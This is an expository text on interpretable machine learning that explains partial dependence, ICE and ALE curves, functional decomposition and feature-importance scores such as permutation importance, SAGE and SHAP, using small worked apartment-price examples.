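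### Seeing, reasoning and acting

Ogmen and colleagues distinguish between perceiving a space, reasoning about it and navigating it. These abilities are related but rely on different brain processes. People who wear glasses that turn the world upside down can learn to cycle through city streets, though the world generally still looks upside down to them. Similarly, someone could learn to navigate a four-dimensional maze without ever seeing it as four-dimensional.

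This seems to be what happened to ten science students with no special knowledge of four-dimensional space in an experiment reported in *4D Exploring System for Intuitive Understanding of 4D Space* (Igarashi and Sawada, 2023). They tried to solve a small maze within a minute, three times in a row, and took between three minutes and almost an hour to do so. Afterwards, all ten said they didn't feel they understood four-dimensional space.

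He and his colleagues called their finding "3 1/2 D perception", because people could use four-dimensional information but there was no evidence that they experienced four dimensions. People also seem to see hypercubes in three-dimensional pieces. According to *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure*, the flat outline of a hypercube can look like up to 28 different three-dimensional forms, each a partial view of the whole. Some mathematicians have reported perceiving four dimensions, but nobody else can check their reports.

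Knowing the mathematics helps. *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning* (Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz, 2021) reports two studies, with 22 and 70 participants, in which people handled hypercubes in virtual reality. People with and without mathematical training gained what the researchers called a non-verbal comprehension of the hypercube, but those with training gained more.

Molnar's claim therefore holds for seeing, as far as anyone has shown, but it is too strong for reasoning and acting. Even the successes would help little with picturing models, because all these experiments stop at four dimensions. A person who could see four dimensions perfectly could picture the graph of a model with three features, only one more than other people can.

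Features are also easier to deal with than spatial dimensions. Aflalo and Graziano point out that a heavy object stays heavy from every angle, whereas its width can become its depth when it turns. A building's floor area and age are more like weight. Nobody has to rotate one into the other, so a plot can represent them in entirely different ways.

### How plots fit more variables in

A flat map with floor area on one axis and number of rooms on the other can show the predicted price as a shade of colour, which leaves the third dimension free for age. But points at the front of a three-dimensional plot hide those behind them. And if people can reliably name only about five levels of brightness, as in the experiments Miller reviewed, they cannot tell 390 thousand from 395 thousand by shade alone.

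Small multiples are copies of the same plot side by side, one for each value of another feature. Five age groups require five panels, and also separating buildings with a lift from those without requires ten. Readers still have to compare the panels, so working memory becomes a limit again.

A slice shows how the prediction varies with one or two features while all the others stay at chosen values. It is exact, but only for those values. In the earlier lift example, a reader who sees only the slice for buildings without a lift will draw the wrong conclusion about the top floor in buildings with one.

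Projections combine many features into two or three new axes. Different inputs can then land on the same point, and software has to choose among infinitely many projections. The apartment formula is a projection onto a single axis, the price. It gives 390 thousand for both an apartment of 100 square metres with four rooms and one of 92.5 square metres with two rooms, so nobody can tell them apart by that number.

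Another approach is to plot every pair of features. With p features, this takes p(p − 1)/2 plots, which is 45 for 10 features and 4,950 for 100.

Even a complete set of pairwise plots can hide every effect that the features have on a model's predictions. For example, a model with three yes-or-no features might predict 400 thousand when an odd number of them are "yes" and 200 thousand otherwise. Suppose all eight combinations are equally common and each plot averages over the feature it leaves out. Once two features are fixed, the third makes the number of yeses odd in half the cases, so the average is always 300 thousand. All three plots are therefore flat, even though the predictions depend on every feature.

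Researchers who work with real measurements also worry about splitting up their variables. *Visualization of four-dimensional X-ray absorption fine structure data* concerns scans that record an energy spectrum at each point of a three-dimensional specimen. The usual method is to sort the points by their similarity to known reference materials and then study the shape of each region. This can miss places whose chemistry is unlike any of the references, so the researchers built a virtual reality display in which users can rotate the data in all four dimensions.

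The surest way to miss nothing is to compute the prediction for every combination of values. With only ten values per feature, that takes 10 to the power p predictions:

| Features | Dimensions of the graph | Pairwise plots | Predictions on a grid of ten values per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 45 | 10 billion |
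| 100 | 101 | 4,950 | 1 followed by 100 zeros |

Someone who looked at one prediction per second would need more than 300 years to see every combination of values for ten features. Plots of average effects avoid this by averaging over most of the combinations, which hides how they differ.

### Does understanding need a picture?

Molnar's argument assumes that someone who cannot picture a model cannot understand all of it. His example, the linear model, gives good reason to doubt this. With ten features, its graph is a hyperplane in 11 dimensions, but the prediction is still calculated as it is with two, by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. If the weight for floor area is 4, an extra square metre adds 4 thousand to the predicted price of every apartment, whatever the other nine values are.

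People can also use the rule to answer the questions they would use a picture for, without imagining a hyperplane. The graph has no peaks or valleys in the middle, because no feature's effect changes direction. The highest prediction is at a corner, where every feature with a positive weight is at its maximum and every feature with a negative weight is at its minimum. If an extra room lowers the price by 15 thousand, 3.75 extra square metres make up for it. Working out how the predictions are distributed across a real market would also require data on the apartments, which a picture of the hyperplane would not contain either.

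Conversely, a person can have a complete picture of a model and still not know how it works. If a neural network has two features and 10,000 parameters, anyone can plot its predictions in three dimensions. They would see what the network predicts for every input, but could not explain how the parameters produce those predictions.

The limit on dimensions matters most for models with many features and no short rule. If a model's ten features can all interact in any way, each of the 10 billion predictions on the grid could be a separate fact, and a few plots or sentences could not replace them. If the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate function of each feature, ten flat plots with ten values each describe the whole grid in 100 numbers. If only the top floor and the lift interact, eight of these plots and one plot of that pair are enough.

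## How does the average prediction change with one feature?

The curves of an additive model are part of the model. When features interact, no set of one-feature curves can reproduce the model exactly, but people still draw them by averaging over the other features. Each curve summarises a feature effect, which is how the prediction changes, usually on average, as one feature changes. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, gives "the limits of human perception" as the reason to plot only one or two features at a time.

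The shape of the curve depends on which cases go into the average. Two standard methods can give results that differ by a factor of two, even on a model small enough to check by hand.

### One floor area for every apartment

The most common method is partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, explains it as what a model would predict on average if one feature had the same value for everyone. A program sets the feature to a value v in every case in the data, leaves the other features as they are and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this for other values of v and joins the averages into a curve. With n cases, and with cᵢ standing for the other features of case i, the formula is:

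PD(v) = [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ)] / n

Take an invented model in which the predicted price in thousands is floor area × rooms, and suppose the data contain four apartments. To compute partial dependence on floor area, the program gives each apartment four different areas and keeps its number of rooms:

| Apartment in the data | Price at 30 m² | Price at 50 m² | Price at 90 m² | Price at 120 m² |
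|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m², 1 room | 30 | 50 | 90 | 120 |
| 50 m², 2 rooms | 60 | 100 | 180 | 240 |
| 90 m², 4 rooms | 120 | 200 | 360 | 480 |
| 120 m², 5 rooms | 150 | 250 | 450 | 600 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 90 | 150 | 270 | 360 |

Each of the first four rows is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It shows the prediction for one apartment as its floor area changes and everything else stays the same, so its formula is ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ). In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed plotting these curves together. Partial dependence is the average of the curves. Here the four ICE curves rise by 1, 2, 4 and 5 thousand per square metre, and their average rises by 3 thousand because the apartments have three rooms on average.

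Only four of the 16 predictions in the table (30, 100, 360 and 600) are for apartments in the data. Partial dependence at 30 square metres is 90 thousand, although the model predicts 30 thousand for the only real apartment of that size. The average is higher because it also includes predictions for 30-square-metre apartments with two, four and five rooms.

### Rooms of six square metres

A 30-square-metre apartment with five rooms would have six square metres per room. This simple formula still gives it a price, but a more flexible model could predict almost anything, because the training data contained nothing similar. Predicting for inputs far from the training data is called extrapolation, and partial dependence requires it whenever features are strongly correlated.

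In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) fitted a decision tree to 200 simulated cases in which two features always had similar values. The partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of the first feature, because it averaged in the tree's predictions for cases with a low first feature and a high second one, and the data contained no such cases. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 simulated data sets, and many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

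More data may not make the curve much more accurate when features are correlated. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and trained boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The true partial dependence curve for one of these features rises by 1 per unit. The curves from the boosted trees had a typical systematic error of 0.54 with 1,250 cases and 0.42 with 10,000. A model made of smooth curves, whose form suited the simulated data, had an error of only about 0.02 with 10,000 cases. The harm from correlated features therefore depends on how well the model extrapolates.

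A dishonest developer can also use extrapolation to hide how a model behaves. Changing the predictions for impossible apartments would change the partial dependence curve but not the predicted price of any real apartment. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes attacks on partial dependence plots and tests them on several data sets, including COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. The COMPAS plots it attacks include the one for race.

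### Using only apartments of about the right size

A marginal plot, or M plot, instead averages the predictions for real apartments whose area is close to v. In the example, it rises from 30 thousand at 30 square metres to 100 thousand at 50, or 3.5 thousand per square metre. But the larger apartment also has an extra room, and the M plot attributes the effect of both to floor area. In the chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, Molnar points out that an M plot would rise with floor area even if a model used only the number of rooms.

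Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. A program divides the range of the feature into intervals that contain about the same number of cases. For each case in an interval, it computes the prediction at the upper end and subtracts the prediction at the lower end, keeping the other features as they are. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. Finally, it subtracts a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data:

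ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

The first sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the second covers the nₖ cases in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. As the intervals shrink, the differences become derivatives and the first sum becomes an integral. Because the program uses differences rather than derivatives, the method also works for decision trees, whose predictions change in jumps.

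With two intervals, the apartments of 30 and 50 square metres go in the first and those of 90 and 120 in the second. Going from 30 to 50 square metres adds 20 thousand to the price of the one-room apartment and 40 thousand to that of the two-room apartment, an average of 30 thousand, or 1.5 thousand per square metre. Going from 50 to 120 square metres adds 280 thousand for four rooms and 350 thousand for five, an average of 315 thousand, or 4.5 thousand per square metre. Before the constant is subtracted, the curve is at 0 for 30 square metres, 30 thousand for 50 and 345 thousand for 120. If straight lines join these points, the constant is about 146 thousand, and the finished curve runs from −146 thousand to +199 thousand.

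The methods give three different answers for the step from 30 to 50 square metres because they answer different questions:

| Method | Rise per m² (thousands) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 3 | How much would the average price rise if all four apartments grew from 30 to 50 m² and kept their rooms? |
| Accumulated local effects | 1.5 | How much would it rise for the two apartments that are really in this range? |
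| M plot | 3.5 | How much more does the model predict for the real 50 m² apartment than for the real 30 m² one, extra room included? |

Someone thinking of enlarging a small apartment needs the figure of 1.5. In the simulation by Heiß and colleagues, the boosted trees' ALE curves were also much closer to the true ALE curve, with a typical systematic error of about 0.05 with 10,000 cases. ALE also takes less computation, because it requires two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points requires 50.

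However, an ALE curve is easy to misread. It rises by 345 thousand from 30 to 120 square metres, but the same increase in area would add 90 thousand to the price of a one-room apartment and 450 thousand to the price of a five-room apartment. Different apartments supply each part of the curve, so the whole curve does not describe any single apartment. It also bends at 50 square metres, although the price of each apartment rises in a straight line.

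Apley worked out a similar case in which a model multiplies two positively correlated features, each averaging zero. The partial dependence curve is flat and the ALE curve is U-shaped. Apley considered the choice between them "largely academic", because people should not interpret single-feature curves on their own when features interact strongly.

Molnar recommends partial dependence when features are uncorrelated or when it gives nearly the same curve as ALE, because partial dependence is simpler to explain. If the curves differ and the features are correlated, he prefers ALE. In his own work, the two curves have usually looked similar even when features were correlated. He adds that people who expect a model will be given new combinations of features may want to know what it predicts for them, but they should choose those combinations deliberately.

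### A flat average over curves that cross

Averaging can also make a feature appear to have no effect. In the earlier example with lifts, being on the top floor lowers the price in buildings without a lift and raises it by the same amount in buildings with one. If half the buildings have a lift, partial dependence on the top floor is flat.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 per unit of one feature when another feature was zero or more, and fell by 5 per unit otherwise. They trained boosted trees on the data. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but the ICE curves formed a cross, with about half rising and half falling.

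A model of house prices in Boston showed the same pattern less clearly. Partial dependence on the age of the homes in a neighbourhood was almost flat, but some of the ICE curves rose and others fell. Goldstein and colleagues shifted all the curves to start at the same point, which made the difference easier to see, and then coloured them by the number of rooms. The predicted price generally rose with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and fell in those with smaller homes.

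A flat curve is therefore unreliable evidence that a feature is unimportant. In *On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting* (2026), one feature had a mostly flat partial dependence curve but a very high importance score from another method. One possible explanation is that opposite effects canceled out.

If a feature does not interact with any other, its ICE curves are parallel, so a reader can check for interactions by looking for curves with different shapes. Identifying which other feature is responsible is harder. Herbinger (2023), in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, plots ICE curves for a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. One curve is for a 19-year-old woman whose predicted chance of survival was 96.7 percent and would have been lower had she been older. That curve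 is easy to follow, but the full plot has 891 curves. Colouring the curves by another feature can help when that feature alone explains the differences, but not when several features do.

### Splitting the data until the curves agree

Regional effects show a separate average curve for each group in the data, a compromise between one overall average curve and hundreds of individual ones. People can choose the groups themselves. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar separates penguins by species and finds that a model's estimate of whether a penguin is female depends on body weight for Adélie penguins but hardly at all for chinstraps.

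Software can also search for the groups. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that tries splitting the data on the other features and keeps the split that makes the curves within each part most alike. It then repeats the search inside each part. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days, and the single average curve hides this difference.

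Splitting the four apartments into those with one or two rooms and those with four or five gives partial dependence curves that rise by 1.5 and 4.5 thousand per square metre. These slopes match those of the ALE curve because each average now includes only similar apartments. The split also removes the five-room apartment from the average at 30 square metres, as long as the curve for large apartments does not extend that far down. *GRANITE* (2026) reports a similar benefit on bike-rental data, where partial dependence and M plots disagreed at extreme values of the weather features but agreed much better within regions.

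Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, trained a neural network with 11 features on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals to measure how much regional curves add to average ones. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3 percent of the variance in the network's predictions. Adding regional curves for the hour of the day and the temperature raised this to 90.2 percent. The curves for the hour showed two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. The software rejected some splits, including one for the working-day feature. That split would have added 5.5 percentage points by itself, but nothing once the hour had its own regions, because both splits described the same interaction.

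Gkolemis and colleagues write that someone who studies these curves understands 90.2 percent of the model's behaviour. They measured how well the curves reproduce the predictions, and a reader may take in much less. The software splits the curve for hour first by whether it is a working day, then by temperature on days off and by year on working days. This makes four curves, each of which applies only under two conditions. To understand how the curves for days off fit together, a reader has to relate three features (hour, working day and temperature) to the prediction, which is about the limit suggested by the 2005 experiment with bar graphs.

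The number of plots also grows quickly. If two rounds of splitting give every feature four regions, ten features need 40 curves. An older method that Herbinger and colleagues discuss usually finds different regions for each feature, so the reader also has to remember which conditions belong to which plot. Their own method can find one set of regions for several features. For models with many features, Herbinger suggests plotting the effects of groups of features, since people cannot make sense of hundreds or thousands of plots.

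Most people who draw these curves don't get regional ones automatically. In a comparison Gkolemis and colleagues checked in July 2026, only one of nine other packages could find regions and draw curves for them, and it was research code. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends adding ICE curves or drawing separate partial dependence curves for different values of a second feature, both of which ordinary software can do.

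### The spread around the average

Even without interactions, a mean curve leaves out most of the distribution of predictions. In the apartment example, partial dependence on floor area runs from 90 to 360 thousand, while the individual predictions run from 30 to 600 thousand. At 120 square metres, the average is 360 thousand, but the four predictions being averaged are 120, 240, 480 and 600 thousand, all more than 100 thousand away from it.

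A plot can show this spread by adding a band around the curve, for example between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the ICE curves at each value. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016) describes software that draws such bounds. A band may be wide because the feature affects cases differently, or because the cases have different prices for other reasons, such as location. Shifting each ICE curve so that it averages zero before drawing the band removes the differences in level, so any remaining spread comes from interactions. Goldstein and colleagues instead plot the slopes of the ICE curves, with a separate panel for the standard deviation of the slopes at each value. Where the standard deviation is close to zero, the average slope is accurate for nearly every case.

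Another kind of band shows the uncertainty in a model's predictions. *Learn-By-Calibrating* (2019) adds these bands to partial dependence plots for the energy output of a power plant. The average curve for relative humidity showed no apparent relationship with output, but the bands around it revealed a more complicated one.

None of these bands shows how predictions are distributed across the real market, because every point on an ICE curve except one is a prediction for a case whose feature value has been changed. A histogram of the actual predictions shows that distribution.

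### Would new data give the same curve?

A curve also depends on which cases are in the data. Without the five-room apartment, the others would have 2.3 rooms on average, and partial dependence would rise by 2.3 thousand per square metre instead of 3. In an additive model, the slope would not change. Heiß and colleagues proved more generally that, once a partial dependence curve is centred, the choice of cases to average over adds error only if the feature interacts with others. This error is inversely proportional to the number of cases. ALE needs more data, because each interval uses only the cases inside it.

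Retraining the model on new data can also change the curve. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends deciding first what the curve is for. Someone describing one particular model can recompute the curve on different samples of cases, but someone studying the real relationship between the feature and the outcome also has to retrain the model several times. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) likewise warns that uncertainty bands for one fixed model understate the uncertainty about that relationship.

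*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) estimates how students' expected maths grades vary with their Portuguese grades. Most of the uncertainty in the resulting curve came from the model rather than from the averaging, and the uncertainty bands were widest for Portuguese grades below 8 and above 17. A curve can also be unreliable at one end for lack of data. In Molnar's example, predicted bike rentals stop falling when the wind speed rises from 25 to 35 kilometres per hour, a range with little data. He recommends marking the data points along the axis so that readers can see where there are few.

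Practitioners have disagreed about whether to draw the curves from the training data or from data the model has not seen. Using unseen data avoids a possible bias, but there is usually less of it. Heiß and colleagues found in simulations that the bias was negligible and the smaller sample did more harm, especially to ALE. For models that had fitted noise in their training data, it was often better still to average the curves from five models, each trained on four fifths of the data and applied to the remaining fifth. They tested only two types of model on data with few features, so these findings may not hold for larger models.

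Models that predict equally well can also have different partial dependence curves. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) compares these curves across a set of nearly equally accurate models. An effect is less likely to be an artifact of one model when the curves agree, but the data do not determine what the effect is when they diverge.

### Reading a curve as cause and effect

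Partial dependence measures a feature's causal effect on the model's prediction, because the program changes the input and records the output. Molnar warns that the same change in the real world may have a different effect. For the pneumonia model in the first section, a partial dependence plot would correctly show that having asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, but it would not show that asthma protects patients.

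*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives an example in which parental income affects a graduate's salary in two ways. Income P raises school funding, which is 2P³ on average, and salary equals funding minus P², plus random variation. If income rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays the same, salary falls by 0.75. If funding rises with income, as it does in this example, salary rises by 1.

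Partial dependence holds funding fixed, so it can at best recover the fall of 0.75. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the partial dependence curve for income rose instead of falling. This is probably because income and funding rise together, so the forest can use either one to predict salary.

A partial dependence curve can estimate a feature's total effect in the world only if the model is accurate and its other features include everything that influences both that feature and the outcome. The model must also leave out anything the feature itself changes, as income changes school funding in this example. Loftus and colleagues propose adding a second model of how the features affect one another, so that changing income also changes funding. The plot can then show either income's total effect on the prediction or its effect with funding held fixed. But someone has to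 supply or learn the second model, and errors in it will make the plot wrong.

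## Which features and combinations drive the predictions?

Nobody can study every curve and every pair of features in a large model, so readers have to choose what to look at. Importance scores help by reducing each feature to a single number, but the many available scores can rank the same features differently. Functional decomposition, which writes a model as a sum of terms for single features, pairs and larger groups, makes these differences easiest to follow.

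### Writing a model as a sum of terms

For a model with p features, the decomposition is:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

Here f₀ is a constant. The first sum has one term for each feature, called its main effect. The second has one term for each pair, and the last term involves all the features together. Every subset of the features has its own term, so a model with p features has 2^p terms. Ten features give 1,024 terms: the constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 larger groups.

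Without further conditions, many decompositions add up to the same model. In the chapter *Feature Interaction*, Molnar imagines a model that prices a big house at 400,000 in a good location and 250,000 in a bad one, and a small house at 200,000 and 150,000. He starts from the small house in the bad location and adds 100,000 for size, 50,000 for location and 100,000 for having both. Someone else could start from the average of the four prices, 250,000. Size then adds or subtracts 75,000, location 50,000 and the interaction 25,000. Both versions reproduce all four prices, but the size of the interaction differs between them.

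The usual condition is that every term except the constant averages zero over each of its features, whatever the values of the others. If the features are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the rest, only one decomposition satisfies this condition. For four equally common kinds of house, that decomposition is the second version. Statisticians call it functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) traces it to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding.

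The terms can be computed in order of how many features they involve. The constant is the average prediction. A main effect is the partial dependence curve minus the constant. The term for a pair is the average prediction at each combination of the two values, minus the constant and both main effects. In *Functional Decomposition*, another chapter of his book, Molnar points out that a formula can be misleading about which terms are present. A model that multiplies two positive features has main effects for both, even though its formula shows only an interaction, because raising either feature always raises the prediction.

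### Dividing up the variance

Take two independent features, x₁ and x₂, that are equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | 2x₁ | x₂ term | 3x₁x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0 and the variance is (36 + 4 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 14. Each of the three terms averages zero over each of its features, so the formula is already decomposed. The terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances of 4 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 9 for the interaction add up to the total.

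A Sobol index is a term's share of the variance. The indices here are 29 percent for x₁, 7 percent for x₂ and 64 percent for the interaction. A feature's total Sobol index also includes every interaction it takes part in, so the total is 13/14 (93 percent) for x₁ and 10/14 (71 percent) for x₂. These totals add up to more than 100 percent because both include the interaction.

Changing x₂ from −1 to +1 raises this model's prediction by 8 when x₁ is +1 and lowers it by 4 when x₁ is −1. A reader who saw only the main effects would miss most of what the model does, because they would think this change always raises the prediction by 2. Predictions from the main effects alone would be wrong by 3 in all four cases.

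### Shuffling a feature or training without it

Permutation importance measures how much a model's prediction error increases when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. Because shuffling is random, programs usually repeat it and average the results. Leo Breiman introduced the method for random forests in 2001.

Suppose the model above matches the true function exactly, so its error is zero before shuffling. Shuffling gives x₁ the wrong sign in half the cases. A wrong sign changes the prediction by 10 when x₂ is +1 and by 2 when x₂ is −1, so the squared error averages (100 + 4) / 2 = 52 in those cases and 26 overall, which is the score for x₁. For x₂, the changes are 8 and 4, so the squared error averages 40 in the affected cases and the score is 20. Shuffling either feature disrupts the interaction as well as that feature's main effect, so both scores include the full effect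 of the interaction.

These scores are twice the variances, 13 and 10, used to compute the total Sobol indices. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet proved in *MDA for random forests* (2021) that this holds for random forests with independent features as the data grow. They also found three definitions of permutation importance in popular random forest software. Two of them would give 26 and 20 here, but the third measures the error differently and would give 13 and 10.

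Another way to remove a feature is to retrain the model without it and measure the increase in error, a method called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). Without x₁, the best prediction is x₂, and the squared error is 13. Without x₂, the best prediction is 2x₁, and the squared error is 10. LOCO measures how much accuracy a feature adds when all the others are available, but it compares two models and so does not describe only the original one. Training a new model for every feature can also be slow. Bénard and colleagues developed a faster method for random forests that ignores the splits on a feature instead of growing a new forest.

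### Sharing out the interactions

Other scores divide each interaction among its features. They use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a group's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the amount they add to the winnings when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides the reduction in a model's error among its features. In the example, always predicting the average gives a squared error of 14. Learning x₁ first reduces the error by 4, and then learning x₂ removes the remaining 10. In the other order, x₂ removes 1 and x₁ removes 13. The averages over the two orders are 8.5 for x₁ and 5.5 for x₂. Each average equals the variance of that feature's main effect plus half the variance of the interaction. With many features there are too many orders to try, so software uses a random sample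 of them.

SHAP values divide up a single prediction in the same way. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) shows that, for independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of. When both features are +1, the prediction is 6, of which x₁ gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and x₂ gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. People often average the absolute SHAP values over the data to get a global score, which here is 2 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. The score for x₁ would also be 2 if the model had no interaction. With the interaction, the absolute SHAP value of x₁ is 3.5 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half, which still averages 2. Even a large interaction can therefore leave a feature's mean absolute SHAP value unchanged.

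Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) point out in *xplainfi* that mean absolute SHAP also differs from the other scores because it measures changes in the prediction, not in the error. Suppose a badly trained model predicts 5x, where the feature x is −1 or +1 and is unrelated to the outcome. Mean absolute SHAP is 5, because x determines the prediction. Permutation importance is zero on new data, because shuffling x doesn't increase the error. SAGE is −25, because the model does worse than always predicting the average.

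### Measuring an interaction by itself

Someone who wants to know which features interact can use the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008. For two features, with every partial dependence function shifted to average zero, it is:

H² = Σᵢ [PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂]² / Σᵢ PD₁₂²

PD₁₂ is the average prediction when both features are fixed, and both sums run over the cases in the data. The numerator measures what is left of PD₁₂ after subtracting the two separate curves. If the features don't interact, nothing is left and H² is zero. In the example, H² is 9/14, or 0.64. Another version measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others together.

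Molnar computed both versions for a random forest that predicts whether a penguin is female. Body mass had the strongest interactions overall, mostly with bill depth and species. He suggests using the statistic to choose which pairs to plot, since it does not show what an interaction looks like.

H² can also be high when an interaction barely affects the predictions. Suppose we divide the coefficients in the example by 100 and add a third feature, so the model becomes 0.02x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 0.03x₁x₂ + 100x₃. H² for x₁ and x₂ is still 0.64, because the formula compares their interaction only with the joint effect of those two features. To fix this, Molnar uses the square root of the numerator instead. With averages in place of sums, this is 3 in the original example and 0.03 in the new one.

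The H-statistic is also slow to compute. A single pair of features can take 2n² predictions for n cases, or two million for 1,000 cases. Using a sample of the cases is faster but makes the result less stable. When features are correlated, the statistic can be misleadingly large and even exceed 1.

### Five scores and three rankings

Adding a third independent feature to the example, with a main effect of 2.5x₃ and no interactions, is enough to make the scores disagree:

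| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the main effect | 4 | 1 | 6.25 | x₃, x₁, x₂ |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | x₃, x₁, x₂ |
| SAGE | 8.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 | x₁, x₃, x₂ |
| Permutation importance | 26 | 20 | 12.5 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| Retraining without the feature | 13 | 10 | 6.25 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |

So x₃ can rank first, second or last in the same model, even though every score is correct. *GRANITE* attributes such disagreements to whether a score includes none, part or all of a feature's interactions. Among scores that measure the same kind of outcome, the only other source of disagreement it identifies is how they treat correlated features.

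In the bike-rental data, whether a day is a working day affects the predictions only through interactions. A score based on main effects would therefore rank this feature last, however much the model relies on it. *GRANITE* splits the data into regions where the scores agree more closely. The rankings then differ by region. On days off, after the early morning, temperature matters more than the year, while on working days the year matters more. With boosted trees, three rounds of splitting removed 94 percent of the disagreement between permutation importance and a score without interactions. But three rounds can produce eight regions, each with its own ranking.

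### When features carry the same information

Correlated features cause larger problems. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest that diagnoses breast cancer with about 97 percent accuracy, yet permutation importance suggests that none of its features matter. Many of the features carry nearly the same information, so the forest can still rely on the others when one is shuffled. The example suggests grouping similar features and training on only one from each group.

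An extreme case shows what the different scores do. Suppose x₂ is always equal to x₁, and the outcome is 2x₁. The models f = 2x₁ and f = x₁ + x₂ then make identical, perfect predictions:

| Score for x₁ and x₂ | Model 2x₁ | Model x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Retraining without the feature | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
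| Marginal SAGE | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Conditional SAGE | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Permutation importance differs between the models because shuffling creates cases where x₁ and x₂ differ. The models disagree only on such cases, which never occur in the data. The same extrapolation beyond the data also distorts partial dependence.

Conditional permutation importance replaces a feature only with values that are plausible given the other features. If x₁ and x₂ carry the same information, the only plausible value of x₁ is its actual value, so nothing changes and the score is zero. Retraining without x₁ also gives a score of zero, because the new model can use x₂. The same is true of x₂, so someone who deleted every feature with a zero score would delete both and lose all the accuracy they provide.

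The two kinds of SAGE differ in how they fill in the features that are not yet known. Marginal SAGE ignores correlations between features, so a feature that the model does not use always gets zero. Conditional SAGE takes correlations into account, so x₂ gets half the credit even when the model does not use it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that the two measure different things and that comparing them directly is not meaningful.

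*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) recommends conditional permutation, retraining or a version of SAGE for finding out whether a feature adds information when all the others are known. It lists permutation importance and both kinds of SAGE as suitable in theory for finding out whether a feature is related to the outcome by itself. *A Principled Approach* disputes this for marginal SAGE, and the table supports the objection, because marginal SAGE gives x₂ a score of zero in the first model even though x₂ by itself predicts the outcome perfectly.

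When features are more weakly correlated, permutation importance mixes several quantities. If x₁ and x₂ in f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ are equal in three quarters of cases, a correlation of 0.5, shuffling x₁ still raises the error by 26. Retraining without x₁ now raises it by only 9.75, because x₂ partly predicts x₁. Bénard and colleagues showed how to split the 26 into three parts. The first is this 9.75, and the second is 13, the increase in error from removing x₁ if the features were independent. The remaining 3.25 comes from the correlation and has no clear interpretation. They concluded that permutation importance is misleading both for choosing a small set of features and for ranking them all, unless the features are independent or the model has no interactions. When the model has no interactions, they considered it quite relevant for ranking.

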